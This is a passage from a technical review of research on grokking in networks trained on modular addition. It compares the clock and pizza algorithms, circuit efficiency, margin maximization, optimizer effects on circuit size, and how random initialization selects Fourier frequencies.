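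Most architectures guarantee the additive form. A perceptron that adds two embeddings from the same table has equal phases by construction. A perceptron that receives the embeddings side by side gives each unit separate weights for a and b, so the unit's input is a function of a plus a function of b. Constant attention also only adds the embeddings. Only learned attention could produce products, so the dispute is about networks that use it, like Model B.

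### What the trained networks contain

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined Zhong and colleagues' original Models A and B using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. In one frequency cluster from each model, two directions accounted for more than 99 percent of the variance, and the points formed a disc. Model B, the supposed clock, looked nearly the same as Model A. In a perceptron whose embeddings were joined end to end (concatenated), four directions each accounted for about 25 percent of the variance, as expected for a torus.

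They then trained 703 networks with one hidden layer (703 of each of four types, according to an appendix) and recorded the pair (a, b) that activated each unit most. They relabeled the numbers so that every unit had frequency 1, which put the pair for any unit with equal phases on the diagonal a = b. The pairs from both kinds of transformer clustered near the diagonal, while those from the concatenated perceptrons spread over the whole grid.

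To compare these distributions, they used maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Between constant and ordinary attention, it was 0.0237 for the pairs of strongest activation and 0.0181 for each unit's average position, weighted by activation. An appendix gives slightly different values for the same comparison, along with the other pairings:

| Networks compared | Strongest activation | Average position |
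|---|---|---|
| Constant and ordinary attention | 0.034 | 0.021 |
| Added embeddings and constant attention | 0.097 | 0.058 |
| Added embeddings and ordinary attention | 0.124 | 0.069 |
| Constant attention and concatenated embeddings | 0.199 | 0.213 |
| Ordinary attention and concatenated embeddings | 0.172 | 0.195 |
| Added and concatenated embeddings | 0.289 | 0.261 |

The two types of attention differ by a small but statistically significant amount.

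Another test used Betti numbers, the first three of which count a shape's connected pieces, loops and enclosed hollows. A disc has the numbers (1, 0, 0), a circle (1, 1, 0) and a torus (1, 2, 1). Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues computed them for networks with one, two and three layers, using 100 seeds for each model. In the first layer, both types of transformer and the perceptrons that add their embeddings mostly had discs, while the perceptrons that concatenate them had tori. In later layers, the transformers and the adding perceptrons had discs or circles, and the concatenating perceptrons went directly from tori to circles. The two types of transformer had nearly identical results, except that the one with ordinary attention had fewer discs in later layers.

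### Whether the same disc means the same computation

The disc in Model B is evidence against the original description of the clock. If attention had computed the sum of the angles, the first-layer units would receive a circle. They mostly receive the plain sum of two points, so most of the multiplication must happen later, in the ReLU units. This is compatible with the earlier finding by Nanda and colleagues that products of waves fit the units' activity, because applying ReLU to a sum of two waves creates products.

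Even a share of variance below 1 percent can matter. If φ and ψ differ by 11 degrees, the inputs are strictly four-dimensional, although only about 1 percent of the variance lies outside the disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues describe attention as a weak nonlinearity. They also found that some units in networks with ordinary attention had inputs that included a wave in a + b, so some multiplication happens before the ReLU units.

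The experiment that isolated single circles suggests that this small remainder affects the model's behavior. With one circle left, Zhong and colleagues' Model B did not fail at the particular values of a − b where Model A did, so it apparently has information about nearly opposite inputs that the disc lacks. Removing the directions outside the disc and checking whether Model B then fails at those values would test this directly, but Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues don't report such an experiment.

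Networks with matching first layers may also differ in what they compute next. Zhong and colleagues mention that a network could read an answer from the disc in another way, by comparing the midpoint's direction with half the angle of each candidate and ignoring the sign. This produces a different pattern of logits from the pizza's, and they rarely saw it in trained networks. Yip and colleagues' network is an actual example of similar first layers with different outputs. It had constant attention, but its complete logits matched the clock's formula better than the pizza's.

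Betti numbers can't settle the question because they ignore distances. A thin circle and a wide ring have the same Betti numbers, but in a wide ring the signal's strength can vary with a − b, and that variation distinguishes the pizza's logits from the clock's. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues show that activity in Model B is strongest when a and b are close on the circle, as in Model A. However, they measured this by summing the activity of all the units in a cluster, which the network never does, and the output weights could cancel much of the pattern before it reaches the logits.

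### The 2023 measures and the training settings

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also applied the two measures that Zhong and colleagues had designed to separate clocks from pizzas. They calculated gradient symmetricity over every combination of a, b and c instead of a sample of 100 triples. Perceptrons with added embeddings and those with concatenated embeddings were at opposite extremes on both measures. Networks with ordinary attention covered a wide range in between and overlapped with those with constant attention, so neither measure could classify every network correctly. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the measures detect only whether the phases are equal.

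The appendix then states that the two types of attention are very close under all metrics, but its own numbers contradict this. The discrepancy between them is 0.208 for distance irrelevance and 0.775 for gradient symmetricity, which the accompanying table labels a very strong difference. The appendix also concludes that both types of transformer are far from vector addition, while the main text presents them as nearly the same as perceptrons that add vectors. The measurements support a more limited claim, that the phases are similar but the gradients of the logits often differ considerably.

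The two groups also trained their networks differently.

| Setting | Zhong and colleagues | Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden units | 512 at the standard width | 1,024 (512 according to another appendix) |
| Pairs used for training | 80% | 90% |
| Pairs per update | the whole training set | 59 |
| Optimizer | AdamW | Adam |
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.00075 (ordinary attention), 0.00025 (constant) |
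| Weight decay | 2 | 0.000025 (ordinary attention), 0.000001 (constant) |

The weight decay values are not directly comparable because AdamW shrinks the weights in a separate step, while the other group added a penalty to the loss. The size of the hidden layer could matter more. Zhong and colleagues found that wider networks need stronger attention to learn a clock, so doubling the hidden layer may have made pizzas more likely. So the new runs don't show what the 2023 sweep would have produced under the same analysis. This objection doesn't apply to the disc in Model B, because that model came from the 2023 training.

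In November 2026, Sager and colleagues still cited the clock and the pizza as different algorithms that different training conditions can produce.

### Input format may matter more than attention

The comparisons between architectures suggest that whether a network adds or concatenates its two input embeddings may matter more than whether its attention is learned, although this conclusion does not appear in any of these papers. In the table of discrepancies, switching from constant to ordinary attention changes the phases by 0.02 to 0.03, while switching from added to concatenated embeddings changes them by 0.26 to 0.29.

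Zhong and colleagues had already seen this effect in a side experiment. One-layer perceptrons behaved "radically" differently when their embeddings were concatenated rather than added, and their correct logits then depended very little on a − b. The perceptrons in Sager and colleagues' study also receive concatenated inputs and resemble the pizza algorithm just as little. Adding the pizza formula to the clock formula explained at most 0.12 percentage points more of the variance in their logits, compared with 19 points for an artificial pizza.

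A plausible explanation is that concatenation gives each unit separate weights for a and b, so the phases can vary freely. Being able to separate the inputs isn't enough by itself. When Zhong and colleagues gave the two inputs different embedding tables and added the results, the network could have kept a and b in separate directions and formed a torus, but it behaved like the networks with one shared table.

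The inference has a gap because the comparisons don't include a transformer whose later layers receive the two inputs side by side. The concatenated networks also differ from one another. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) trained perceptrons on concatenated one-hot inputs with p = 97 and found that the input weights form near-perfect square waves, which jump between two levels. A sine wave captures only about 81 percent of a square wave's variance. The phases still followed McCracken and colleagues' rule that the output phase equals the sum of the two input phases. The result supports their general scheme, but their formula for a unit is only an approximation in such networks.

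### The same dispute over group multiplication

Numbers under modular addition form a group, a set with a rule for combining any two elements, an identity element and an inverse for every element. Permutations under composition form another. Researchers who trained networks to compose permutations have also disagreed about what the networks learn. McCracken and colleagues, who favor an explanation based on cosets, describe that dispute.

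In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that networks use representations in the mathematical sense, which assign a matrix to each element of a group so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the elements. For modular addition, the matrices can be rotations, and multiplying two rotations adds their angles. The clock algorithm is therefore a special case of this proposal.

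In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander and colleagues (2024) examined networks trained on permutations under the same conditions, but described the networks in terms of cosets instead. For example, all permutations that move the first object to the third place form one coset. This kind of information is easy to combine. If one permutation moves the first object to the third place and the next moves whatever is in the third place to the fifth, the first object ends up fifth.

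The coset and representation descriptions are closely related, because cosets themselves provide a representation. Multiplying by a permutation rearranges the cosets, and a matrix of zeros and ones can record each rearrangement. *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) proposes one account of both. McCracken and colleagues suggest instead that networks trained on any group use exact or approximate cosets. They tested this only on modular addition and rely on Stander and colleagues for permutations, so whether it holds for other groups remains open.

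Here the two sides describe networks trained the same way, so they disagree mostly about which description is more accurate. In the clock and pizza dispute, the networks also differ in architecture, and a common description could miss a real difference between them.

### What "the same algorithm" has to mean

McCracken and colleagues define an algorithm by the strategy of the whole network. In this case, the network chooses a few frequencies, uses each one to narrow down the possible answers, and adds the scores. The clock and the pizza are the same algorithm by this definition, and would be even if Model B multiplied coordinates exactly as Zhong and colleagues first described. The definition leaves out the step where the two differ, and almost any solution that uses circles would count as the same algorithm.

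Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues propose that all these networks approximate one map from the torus to the circle:

(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) → (x₁x₃ − x₂x₄, x₁x₄ + x₂x₃).

These are the two trigonometric identities of the clock. Any network that starts with the inputs on circles and ends with the right sum on a circle computes this map, so the map alone describes the task, not how the network does it. The claim is more informative when it is about the intermediate shapes. By that standard, Models A and B match closely, but the concatenated networks count as the same only if a torus and its projection count as the same representation.

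Zhong and colleagues need a finer definition of an algorithm that includes the operations between the embedding and the logits. They identify the pizza by the factor in its logits that depends on a − b, and by that standard Models A and B still differ. Their claim that Model B uses the clock also requires it to multiply coordinates mainly through attention, but the disc in its first layer is evidence against that. Model B may instead work mostly on the pizza's disc and use attention to handle the pairs for which the disc fails. In that case, whether it uses a second algorithm or an improved pizza depends on whether the correction counts as part of the algorithm.

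## The case that the objective and the optimizer choose the solution

The objective and the optimizer may determine which solution a network groks. The objective is the loss on the training pairs plus any penalty on the weights, and the optimizer turns its gradient into weight updates. Several solutions may fit the training pairs perfectly but score differently on the full objective. On this view, a network with a given architecture ends up with the solution that scores best, or with the one that the optimizer's updates keep strengthening. The random start and the course of training would affect only how long the network takes to reach that solution.

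### Circuit efficiency

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, describe grokking as a competition between circuits inside one network. Their objective is

cross-entropy + (α/2) · ‖θ‖²,

where ‖θ‖ is the length of the vector of all the weights and α sets the strength of weight decay. Cross-entropy is the standard loss for classifiers. It keeps falling after a circuit gets every training pair right, because larger logits make the answers more confident. But larger logits require larger weights, which the second term penalizes. A circuit is efficient if it produces large logits from small weights. Growing an efficient circuit lowers the loss more for the same penalty, so training shifts weight toward it.

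A memorizing circuit has to store every additional training pair, so it becomes less efficient as the training set grows. A general circuit already gives the right answer for new pairs, so its efficiency stays the same. Varma and colleagues confirmed both predictions in one-layer transformers with p = 113. They then trained networks on the complete addition table and continued training on only a small part of it. When that part was below a critical size, test accuracy fell from 100 percent to nearly zero, and the critical size was the same for every strength of weight decay they tried. The current objective can therefore override a general solution that a network has already learned.

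The same argument applies to two general circuits, such as a clock and a pizza, so the network should end up using the more efficient one. The size of the training set should make little difference, because both circuits handle new pairs. The strength of weight decay should not matter much either, since it penalizes both in the same way. Architecture should matter, because it determines how efficiently a network can multiply, and the attention-rate sweep by Zhong and colleagues fits this. But Varma and colleagues measured general circuits only as a group, so their data don't show whether clocks or pizzas are more efficient.

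They did find that efficiency varies considerably between seeds. They suspect that some sets of frequencies are more efficient than others and that the initial weights determine which set gradient descent finds. If so, training doesn't always reach the most efficient circuit. In 200 runs with training sets slightly above the critical size, test accuracy often stayed at an intermediate level for a long time, sometimes millions of passes, before rising again. They speculate that each rise comes from a more efficient general circuit that took longer to learn.

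Their simplified model of competing circuits shows why such a replacement might fail. In a network with κ layers, doubling every weight multiplies the logits by 2 to the power κ. If two circuits with separate weights supply shares s₁ and s₂ of the logits, the penalty is therefore proportional to

s₁^(2/κ) · P₁² + s₂^(2/κ) · P₂²,

where P₁ and P₂ are the lengths of the weight vectors that each circuit would need to supply all of the logits alone. With κ = 2, the penalty is lowest when the more efficient circuit does everything, and every shift of work toward it helps. With κ = 3, small shares are disproportionately expensive. Moving the first 1 percent of the work to a new circuit costs 4.6 percent of that circuit's full penalty and saves only 0.7 percent of the old one's. The total goes up at first even if the new circuit is considerably more efficient, so a network can get stuck with the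 worse one. In deeper networks, then, the objective may favor one circuit while the starting point decides whether training reaches it.

The account also relies on weight decay, but Power and colleagues saw grokking without it. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent similarly tends toward small weights even when the objective doesn't penalize large ones.

### Margin maximization

Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, worked out what the solution with the largest margin looks like for one kind of network. The margin on an input pair is the logit of the right answer minus the highest wrong logit, and the network's margin is the smallest one over all pairs. Larger weights produce larger margins, so networks have to be compared at the same weight size. An earlier theorem links the margin to training by showing that, as the penalty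 on the weights shrinks toward zero, the networks with the lowest total loss approach the largest margin possible for their weight size. The margin at a fixed weight size resembles efficiency, but it counts only the pair on which the network does worst.

Their networks have one hidden layer of units that square their input. For inputs a and b, each unit computes (u_a + v_b)² and adds this, multiplied by an output weight z_c, to the logit of each candidate c. Morwani and colleagues prove that if such a network has at least 4(p − 1) units and the largest possible margin on the complete table, every active unit has the form

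u_a = λ cos(wa + φ), v_b = λ cos(wb + ψ), z_c = λ cos(wc + φ + ψ),

with w = 2πk/p as before. Each unit therefore has a single frequency k, and the network as a whole uses all (p − 1)/2 frequencies.

Units specialize in a single frequency because a unit's contribution to the average margin is a sum over frequencies, and each term is a product of three strengths, one for each set of weights. The size limit applies to the squares of these strengths, so splitting a unit equally between two frequencies divides each strength by √2. Each product then falls from 1 to 0.35, and the two products add up to only 0.71.

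In experiments with p = 71 and 500 hidden units, networks with squaring units came close to the predicted margin, and nearly every unit had a single frequency. With ReLU units and ordinary weight decay, the strongest frequency typically accounted for about 90 percent of the sum of a unit's squared input weights. Both kinds of network spread their units almost evenly over all the frequencies. This may help explain why McCracken and colleagues' perceptrons with one hidden layer and no learned embedding used nearly every frequency. The theorem doesn't cover networks with an embedding or more layers.

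Maximizing the margin also rules out some solutions that get every sum right. Morwani and colleagues construct a lookup table with two units for each pair of inputs. Even with the best scaling of its weights, its margin is smaller than the Fourier solution's by a factor of about √(p/2), or about 6 for p = 71. However, a network could not learn this table from only part of the data, so it is not a realistic alternative.

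The pizza is a more realistic rival. Morwani and colleagues mention Zhong and colleagues' algorithms without ranking them, but their formulas allow a comparison. Take many squaring units with the same frequency and average their contributions to the logits. If φ and ψ vary independently, the average is proportional to

½ cos(w(a + b − c)),

which is the clock's logit. If φ = ψ in every unit, it is proportional to

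cos²(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b − c)),

which depends on a − b as the pizza's logit does, except that the factor is squared. In the same units, and with all frequencies equally represented, the smallest margin is p/4 with independent phases and p/8 with equal phases. Equal phases do worse because they also raise the scores of two wrong candidates, 2a and 2b (mod p).

With weights of the same size, the clock's logits therefore have twice the margin of the pizza's. A network can produce the clock's logits this way only if it has separate weights for the two inputs, so that φ and ψ can differ. This is consistent with Zhong and colleagues' perceptrons with side-by-side embeddings, which showed no pizza pattern. Architecture seems to determine which solutions are available, and the objective then favors the one with the larger margin.

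The theorem describes the optimum but not how training reaches it. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) follows the training of a similar network with squaring units and finds that the network learns Fourier features one at a time, but notes that there is still no precise theory of why these features emerge.

The theorem also leaves the number of active units open. Doubling all the weights of a squaring unit multiplies its contribution by eight. Morwani and colleagues measure the network's size by cubing the length of each unit's weight vector and adding the cubes, so this measure grows at the same rate. One large unit can then replace eight small ones without changing the total size or the margin. Ordinary weight decay adds squares instead, so for squaring units it would favor a few large ones. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, doubling the weights multiplies both the contribution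 and the ordinary penalty by four, so large and small circuits are tied again and something other than the margin has to break the tie.

### Circuits of different sizes for one algorithm

Sager and colleagues studied this by training perceptrons with different learning rules. A learning rule combines a method for computing each neuron's error signal, which they call its credit, with an optimizer that turns these signals into weight updates. In their reference rule, a neuron's credit is the gradient of the loss with respect to its incoming weights, and the optimizer is Adam. The networks had two hidden layers of 256 ReLU units and trained on 60 percent of the pairs for p = 31.

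To measure the size of the circuit in the first hidden layer, they took the length aⱼ of each neuron's vector of outgoing weights and computed

effective number of neurons = (Σ aⱼ)² / Σ aⱼ².

If 100 neurons have equally strong outgoing weights and the others have none, the result is 100. Dividing this by the number of neurons in the layer gives the participation, which is 1 if all the neurons contribute equally.

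The reference rule produced circuits with about 154 effective neurons. About 84 of the 256 neurons were nearly unused, with outgoing weights less than a tenth as strong as the average. Sager and colleagues then rescaled every neuron's gradient to the same length, without changing its direction, before passing it to Adam. This credit equalization raised the effective number to about 254 and left no neuron nearly unused. The length of the full weight vector (26.1 against 26.7) and the average margin on the training pairs (5.0 against 5.2) hardly changed, so the two circuits score almost equally on the objective. Test accuracy fell slightly, from 99.8 to 97.6 percent.

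Outgoing weights alone can mislead, because a ReLU network can weaken a neuron's outgoing weights and strengthen its incoming ones without changing any answer. Sager and colleagues therefore also weighted each neuron by its average activity, and the effective number of neurons rose from about 88 to 208. When neurons were weighted by how much removing them changes the correct logit, the number rose from about 108 to 205. The increase appears under both measures, but the equalized circuit is less evenly spread than the outgoing weights suggest.

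Every learning rule that grokked produced the same Fourier-based algorithm, and none produced the pizza algorithm. For both the reference and the equalized networks, a sum of terms in cos(w(a + b − c)), fitted only to the training pairs, classified every held-out pair correctly. But those terms explained 57 percent of the variance in the logits of the reference networks and 42 percent for the equalized ones, so this shared description is far from complete. The remaining variance differed from seed to seed, so it gives little sign of a second algorithm.

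The representation changed somewhat along with the circuit. The equalized networks spread the computation over more frequencies as well as more neurons. When Sager and colleagues kept only the six strongest of the 15 input frequencies, the reference networks still got 86 percent of the held-out pairs right, but the equalized networks got only 69 percent.

### Why neurons fall out of use

Adam divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradient, so a weight with tiny gradients takes steps about as large as one with big gradients. The reference rule adds a weight decay term to the gradient before this division. If a neuron's gradient is small, the sum consists mostly of the decay term, and Adam enlarges it to a full-sized step that mainly shrinks the neuron's weights.

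Sager and colleagues conclude that a neuron stays in use when its credit is large relative to the part of its update that doesn't come from the gradient. They tested this by rescaling the gradient and the decay term separately, neuron by neuron:

| Gradient | Decay term | Participation | Nearly unused neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| unchanged | unchanged | 0.606 | 84 |
| equalized | unchanged | 0.993 | 0 |
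| unchanged | divided by the equalization factor | 0.993 | 0 |
| equalized | multiplied by the equalization factor | 0.574 | 92 |

Whether the circuit spreads depends on the ratio between equal credit and the decay term. Equal credit does not spread the circuit if the decay term changes in proportion, and adjusting the decay alone is enough to spread it.

The same condition applied when the competing term was the decay of a trainable multiplier on each neuron. It applied less completely to the small constant that Adam adds to its divisor, where keeping each neuron's ratio fixed removed only about half of the effect of equalization. In a 30-million-parameter language model trained with Adam and the same form of weight decay, balancing the decay against each unit's gradient reduced the share of nearly unused units from 24 to 1.3 percent.

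The adjustment has to be separate for each neuron. Participation reached 0.99 when each neuron had its own factor, 0.75 when two neurons shared one, and 0.70 when four did. In groups of eight or more, it stayed near the reference value of 0.60.

Sager and colleagues also replaced Adam with eight other optimizers. Seven of them, including RMSProp, Lion, Muon and Shampoo, produced participation between 0.47 and 0.61. The eighth, Nero, rescales each neuron's gradient separately and reached 0.986. But Nero also ran without weight decay and holds the length of each neuron's incoming weights fixed, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rescaling. AdamW, a variant of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient, reached 0.91 without any equalization, so much of the difference in circuit size comes from how weight decay enters the update.

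In another control, Sager and colleagues kept the unequal credits of the reference rule but assigned them to different neurons at random on every step. Participation rose to 0.992, so a circuit becomes concentrated only if the same neurons keep receiving the strong signals. In a simplified linear network, ordinary gradient descent preserves the initial ratios between the units' contributions, so units that start out stronger stay stronger. Equalization makes all units in this network grow by the same amount, so the random initial differences become unimportant.

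### Changing the rule after grokking

If the current learning rule determines the circuit, changing the rule should reorganize a network that has already grokked. Sager and colleagues trained networks with the reference rule for 20,000 passes through the data and then switched them to credit equalization. Participation rose from 0.60 to above 0.95 within 300 passes and later reached 0.99, while test accuracy stayed above 98 percent. Networks that continued with the reference rule stayed at about 0.60.

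The opposite switch was much slower. Networks that had grokked with equalization fell from 0.99 to about 0.7 over 30,000 passes with the reference rule and were still falling at the end. They may eventually reach 0.60, but the experiment doesn't show this.

Circuit size also affects what a network can learn next. Sager and colleagues continued training addition networks on another operation with the reference rule and counted the passes until test accuracy reached 90 percent.

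| New operation | From a concentrated circuit | From a distributed circuit | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | 640 | 1,540 | 1,410 |
| Multiplication | 1,800 | 1,940 | 1,200 |

Subtraction can reuse the frequencies learned for addition, but the network has to combine them differently. The nearly unused neurons of a concentrated circuit seem to help it do this. When Sager and colleagues removed them before the new training, subtraction took 1,204 passes instead of 652, an increase equal to about two thirds of the gap between the concentrated and distributed circuits. Multiplication doesn't share the frequencies of addition, and earlier training on addition slowed it down with either circuit. When the new task only relabeled the answers, as in (a + b + 7) mod p, networks with either circuit learned it much faster than a new network did, and the concentrated circuit had no consistent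 advantage.

Spare neurons also make a concentrated circuit easier to compress. It kept test accuracy above 90 percent after losing 62 percent of its neurons, starting with the weakest, while the distributed circuit could lose only 20 percent. But the distributed circuit better tolerates losing its most important neurons. When Sager and colleagues removed the most important neuron at each step, its accuracy fell below 50 percent after about 61 removals, compared with 23 for the concentrated circuit.

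The subtraction test also suggests that the earlier rule still affects a network after the switch. Networks that had switched to equalization after grokking took 1,052 passes to learn subtraction, compared with 608 for those that had kept the reference rule. Networks trained with equalization from the start took about 1,500 to 1,600, even though their participation was the same 0.99. This last comparison is only suggestive because it uses separate sets of runs. If it holds up, two networks with the same objective, current rule and measured circuit size can still differ because of their training history.

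### Grokked and steadily trained networks

In *Grokking vs. Learning*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025) trained perceptrons with one hidden layer on 70 percent of the pairs for p = 113. They changed only the scale of the initial weights, keeping the data, architecture and weight penalty the same. The networks grokked when the initial weights were large. When they were small, training and test accuracy rose without a long delay between them.

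Manning-Coe and colleagues compared what the networks had learned by splitting each neuron's weights into sine and cosine waves and measuring how concentrated the weights were in a few of them. The measure is 1 if a single wave accounts for all of a neuron's weights, 0.5 if the sine and cosine of one frequency contribute equally, and close to 0 if many waves contribute. It averaged 0.43 for grokked networks and 0.53 for steadily trained ones, so both kinds rely on neurons with mostly one frequency each. This doesn't show that they share an algorithm, since clock and pizza networks can both have such neurons.

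Among steadily trained networks, smaller initial weights made the network more tolerant of having its smallest weights deleted, but led to a somewhat higher training loss. Among grokked networks, the initial scale made no significant difference. The pattern disappeared when Manning-Coe and colleagues raised the number of pairs per update from 64 to 200, so it depends on the details of the optimization.

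In the most extreme case, with small initial weights and ten times the usual weight decay, deleting 95 percent of the weights caused a 5 percent drop in accuracy. Localization in those networks was nearly ten times lower, which suggests that the Fourier representation was breaking down. The claim that both routes lead to the same features therefore holds for ordinary settings but not at this extreme.

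This is evidence against the strict view that training pressure decides everything. Both groups had the same objective, but the scale of the initial weights changed how they encoded the solution. They learned the same kind of feature whichever path training took.

### Weight decay and wrong labels

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, found a case in which the objective selects between two kinds of generalizing solution. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 2,000 units on 80 percent of the pairs for p = 113 and replaced a tenth of the training labels with random answers. Without weight decay, the networks fitted every label, right or wrong, and failed on held-out pairs. With a weight decay of 0.0001, they got nearly all the held-out pairs right but reproduced the wrong labels. At 0.0005, they still generalized well and no longer reproduced the wrong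 labels. At 0.001, training did not converge.

Held-out accuracy is nearly the same in the two middle settings, although one network has stored a list of exceptions and the other has not. Weight decay determines whether the network stores exceptions, as circuit efficiency predicts, since storing them requires extra weight. However, the study gives no reason to think that the two networks add in different ways apart from the stored exceptions. Wang and colleagues found no condition that switches a network between the clock and pizza algorithms.

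They also explain how the objective and chance can act together. When the initial weights are small, the frequencies within a neuron grow almost independently. The objective sets how strong a frequency must be at the start to outgrow weight decay, and the random initial weights determine which one grows fastest and comes to dominate the neuron.

### Whether another algorithm was available

In these experiments the algorithm stayed fixed while the circuit varied, as one would expect if the objective determines the algorithm and the optimizer determines the circuit. But Sager and colleagues checked for pizzas only in perceptrons with separate weights for the two inputs. By the margin calculation above, the clock's logits have a clear advantage in such networks, at least with squaring units. If only one algorithm is competitive, every learning rule will produce it, so the experiments could hardly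 have shown a rule changing the algorithm.

Experiments on transformers add a little evidence. Sager and colleagues trained one with an unusually wide layer of 4,096 ReLU units for p = 31, and equalization raised its participation from 0.61 to 0.99. Terms in cos(w(a + b − c)) explained 99 percent of the variance in its logits with and without equalization. That would rule out a plain pizza algorithm, but not one with strong companion circles, as in Yip and colleagues' network. In a transformer like the one Nanda and colleagues analyzed, participation was already 0.955, and equalization made no difference.

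A better test would vary the optimizer in transformers near the boundary in the attention-rate sweep, where both clocks and pizzas occur. If the optimizer helps determine which algorithm a network learns, changing it should move the boundary. If the objective and the optimizer fully determine the algorithm, networks that differ only in their initial weights should all learn the same one at any given attention rate.

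## The case that random initialization chooses the solution

Two networks can have the same architecture, objective, optimizer and training data but start from different random weights. If they learn different solutions, the factors they share didn't fully determine the solution, and chance determined the rest. Chance might determine only details, such as which frequencies a network uses, or it might determine the algorithm itself. Experiments on modular addition and related tasks provide strong evidence that chance determines details. The clearest evidence that it can determine the algorithm comes from a sorting task.

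### Why the objective can't choose a frequency

When p is prime, no frequency is better than another. Suppose we relabel the numbers by multiplying each by the same nonzero s, mod p. Every correct sum stays correct, because sa + sb = s(a + b). A network with relabeled inputs and outputs therefore does the task equally well, with weights of the same size but different frequencies, and a suitable s can turn any frequency into any other. The random choice of training pairs disturbs this symmetry a little, but it doesn't favor any particular frequency in advance.

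*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) proves a version of this for groups in general. If a group has enough symmetry, each basic representation that could win is equally likely to do so from a random start.

The argument applies to single frequencies but not to whole sets of them. Relabeling preserves the ratios between frequencies, so sets with different ratios can differ in efficiency, as Varma and colleagues suspected.

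### Which frequencies survive

Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, studied what determines which frequencies a network keeps. They trained perceptrons with concatenated embeddings on addition mod 59, where there are 29 possible frequencies. A random embedding contains a small component at each frequency. By the end of training, three to five frequencies remained, each represented as a circle, and the rest had shrunk to almost nothing.

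They measured the strength of frequency k in the embedding by its signal, ‖F_k‖², where

F_k = Σₙ e^(−2πikn/p) · Eₙ

and Eₙ is the embedding of the number n. They then created ten random embeddings and trained 50 networks from each, with new weights in the other layers and a new choice of training pairs every time. The stronger a frequency's initial signal, the more often it survived, with a correlation of 0.85. Networks with the same initial embedding still ended up with different frequencies, so the other weights or the training pairs also mattered. The experiment varied these together and can't separate them.

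Interventions confirmed that the initial signal has a causal effect on which frequencies survive. A frequency almost always survived when Ding and colleagues made it much stronger than the others before training, and rarely survived when they made it much weaker. In embeddings that started with two strong frequencies and almost nothing at the others, the strongest always survived, but training sometimes revived a weak one instead of keeping the second strongest.

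Early growth also predicts survival. A classifier that used each frequency's initial signal and its growth over the first few steps separated survivors from the rest with 83.8 percent accuracy. That accuracy is weak evidence by itself, because if three to five of the 29 frequencies survive, always predicting that a frequency will die out is right 83 to 90 percent of the time. The correlation and the interventions are better evidence.

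The training setup still influences how many frequencies survive. Networks with larger embeddings kept more frequencies, and networks trained with stronger weight decay kept fewer. Without weight decay, all the frequencies survived and the networks failed to generalize.

### Equations for the competition

Ding and colleagues compared the frequencies to species that compete for limited resources. In ecology, the Lotka–Volterra equations describe a prey population x and a predator population y:

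dx/dt = αx − βxy, dy/dt = δxy − γy.

The products xy represent encounters between the two species. Ding and colleagues replaced the populations with the signals of the frequencies and included a product for every pair. The equations fitted the training curves almost perfectly but had so many free parameters that the trajectories computed from them soon became unstable. A simpler version without products worked better:

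dxᵢ/dt = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼxⱼ + bᵢ.

Here xᵢ is the signal of frequency i. Frequency j helps frequency i grow when Aᵢⱼ is positive and holds it back when Aᵢⱼ is negative. The fit remained good even with most of these coefficients forced to zero. Some pairs of circles competed and others helped each other, which is consistent with a network's need for several circles.

These equations describe competition better than they predict it, because Ding and colleagues fitted the coefficients to the first 1,000 steps of a completed run instead of deriving them from the initial weights.

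He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, derived equations for a simpler network from gradient descent itself. Their network has one hidden layer of squaring units and small initial weights, and each unit adds its weights for a and b from a single table. At the start, a unit's input and output weights are mixtures of waves at every frequency. For one frequency in one unit, let α and β be the sizes of the input and output waves, and φ and ψ their phases. The output wave supports the right answers best when ψ = 2φ, so D = 2φ − ψ measures the misalignment. Early in training,

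dα/dt ≈ 2p · αβ · cos D

dβ/dt ≈ p · α² · cos D

dD/dt ≈ −p · (4β − α²/β) · sin D.

Other frequencies don't appear in these equations, so at this stage each frequency grows independently. Growth speeds up with size, so a small initial lead widens. Suppose two frequencies are perfectly aligned, with α = √2 · β, and one starts 10 percent larger. Under these equations, the larger one is twice the size of the other by the time it has grown tenfold, and eleven times the size by the time it has grown a hundredfold. If all frequencies start at the same size, the one with the smallest misalignment outgrows the others.

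This explains how random weights can select a unit's frequency, but not why a whole network should keep only a few. He and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 512 units for p = 23. Each unit settled on one frequency, but together the units covered all 11. In a network this wide, the seed affects which unit gets which frequency, but the network uses all 11 with any seed. Ding and colleagues' units all read from one trainable embedding, which may be why their whole network ended up using only a few frequencies.

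The equations also depend on the inputs representing all frequencies equally, as one-hot vectors do. *Alternating Gradient Flows* studies an encoding made of three waves with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. Such an encoding can favor some frequencies, so that random initialization has less influence on which ones the network learns. Wang and colleagues likewise trace the selection of frequencies to the statistics of the training data, rather than assuming from the start that waves are the right way to describe the weights.

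Some starting points prevent a unit from settling on any frequency. Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, analyzed a single ReLU unit trained on the complete table without weight decay. If only the pair 0 + 0 activates the unit, and the unit lowers the logit of the right answer, training reduces its activity to zero. Its gradient then vanishes and its weights freeze. At the simplest such starting point, they freeze with equal strength at every frequency. Nearby starting points also fail to produce a single frequency, so the failure has a positive probability under random initialization. Because a single unit can't solve modular addition, the result limits theories of how units specialize but doesn't show that whole networks fail.

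### Different representations for group multiplication

In other groups, the counterparts of frequencies are the irreducible representations, the basic sets of matrices from which all of a group's other representations can be built. These can differ in size, so the options that random initialization selects from may not be equivalent.

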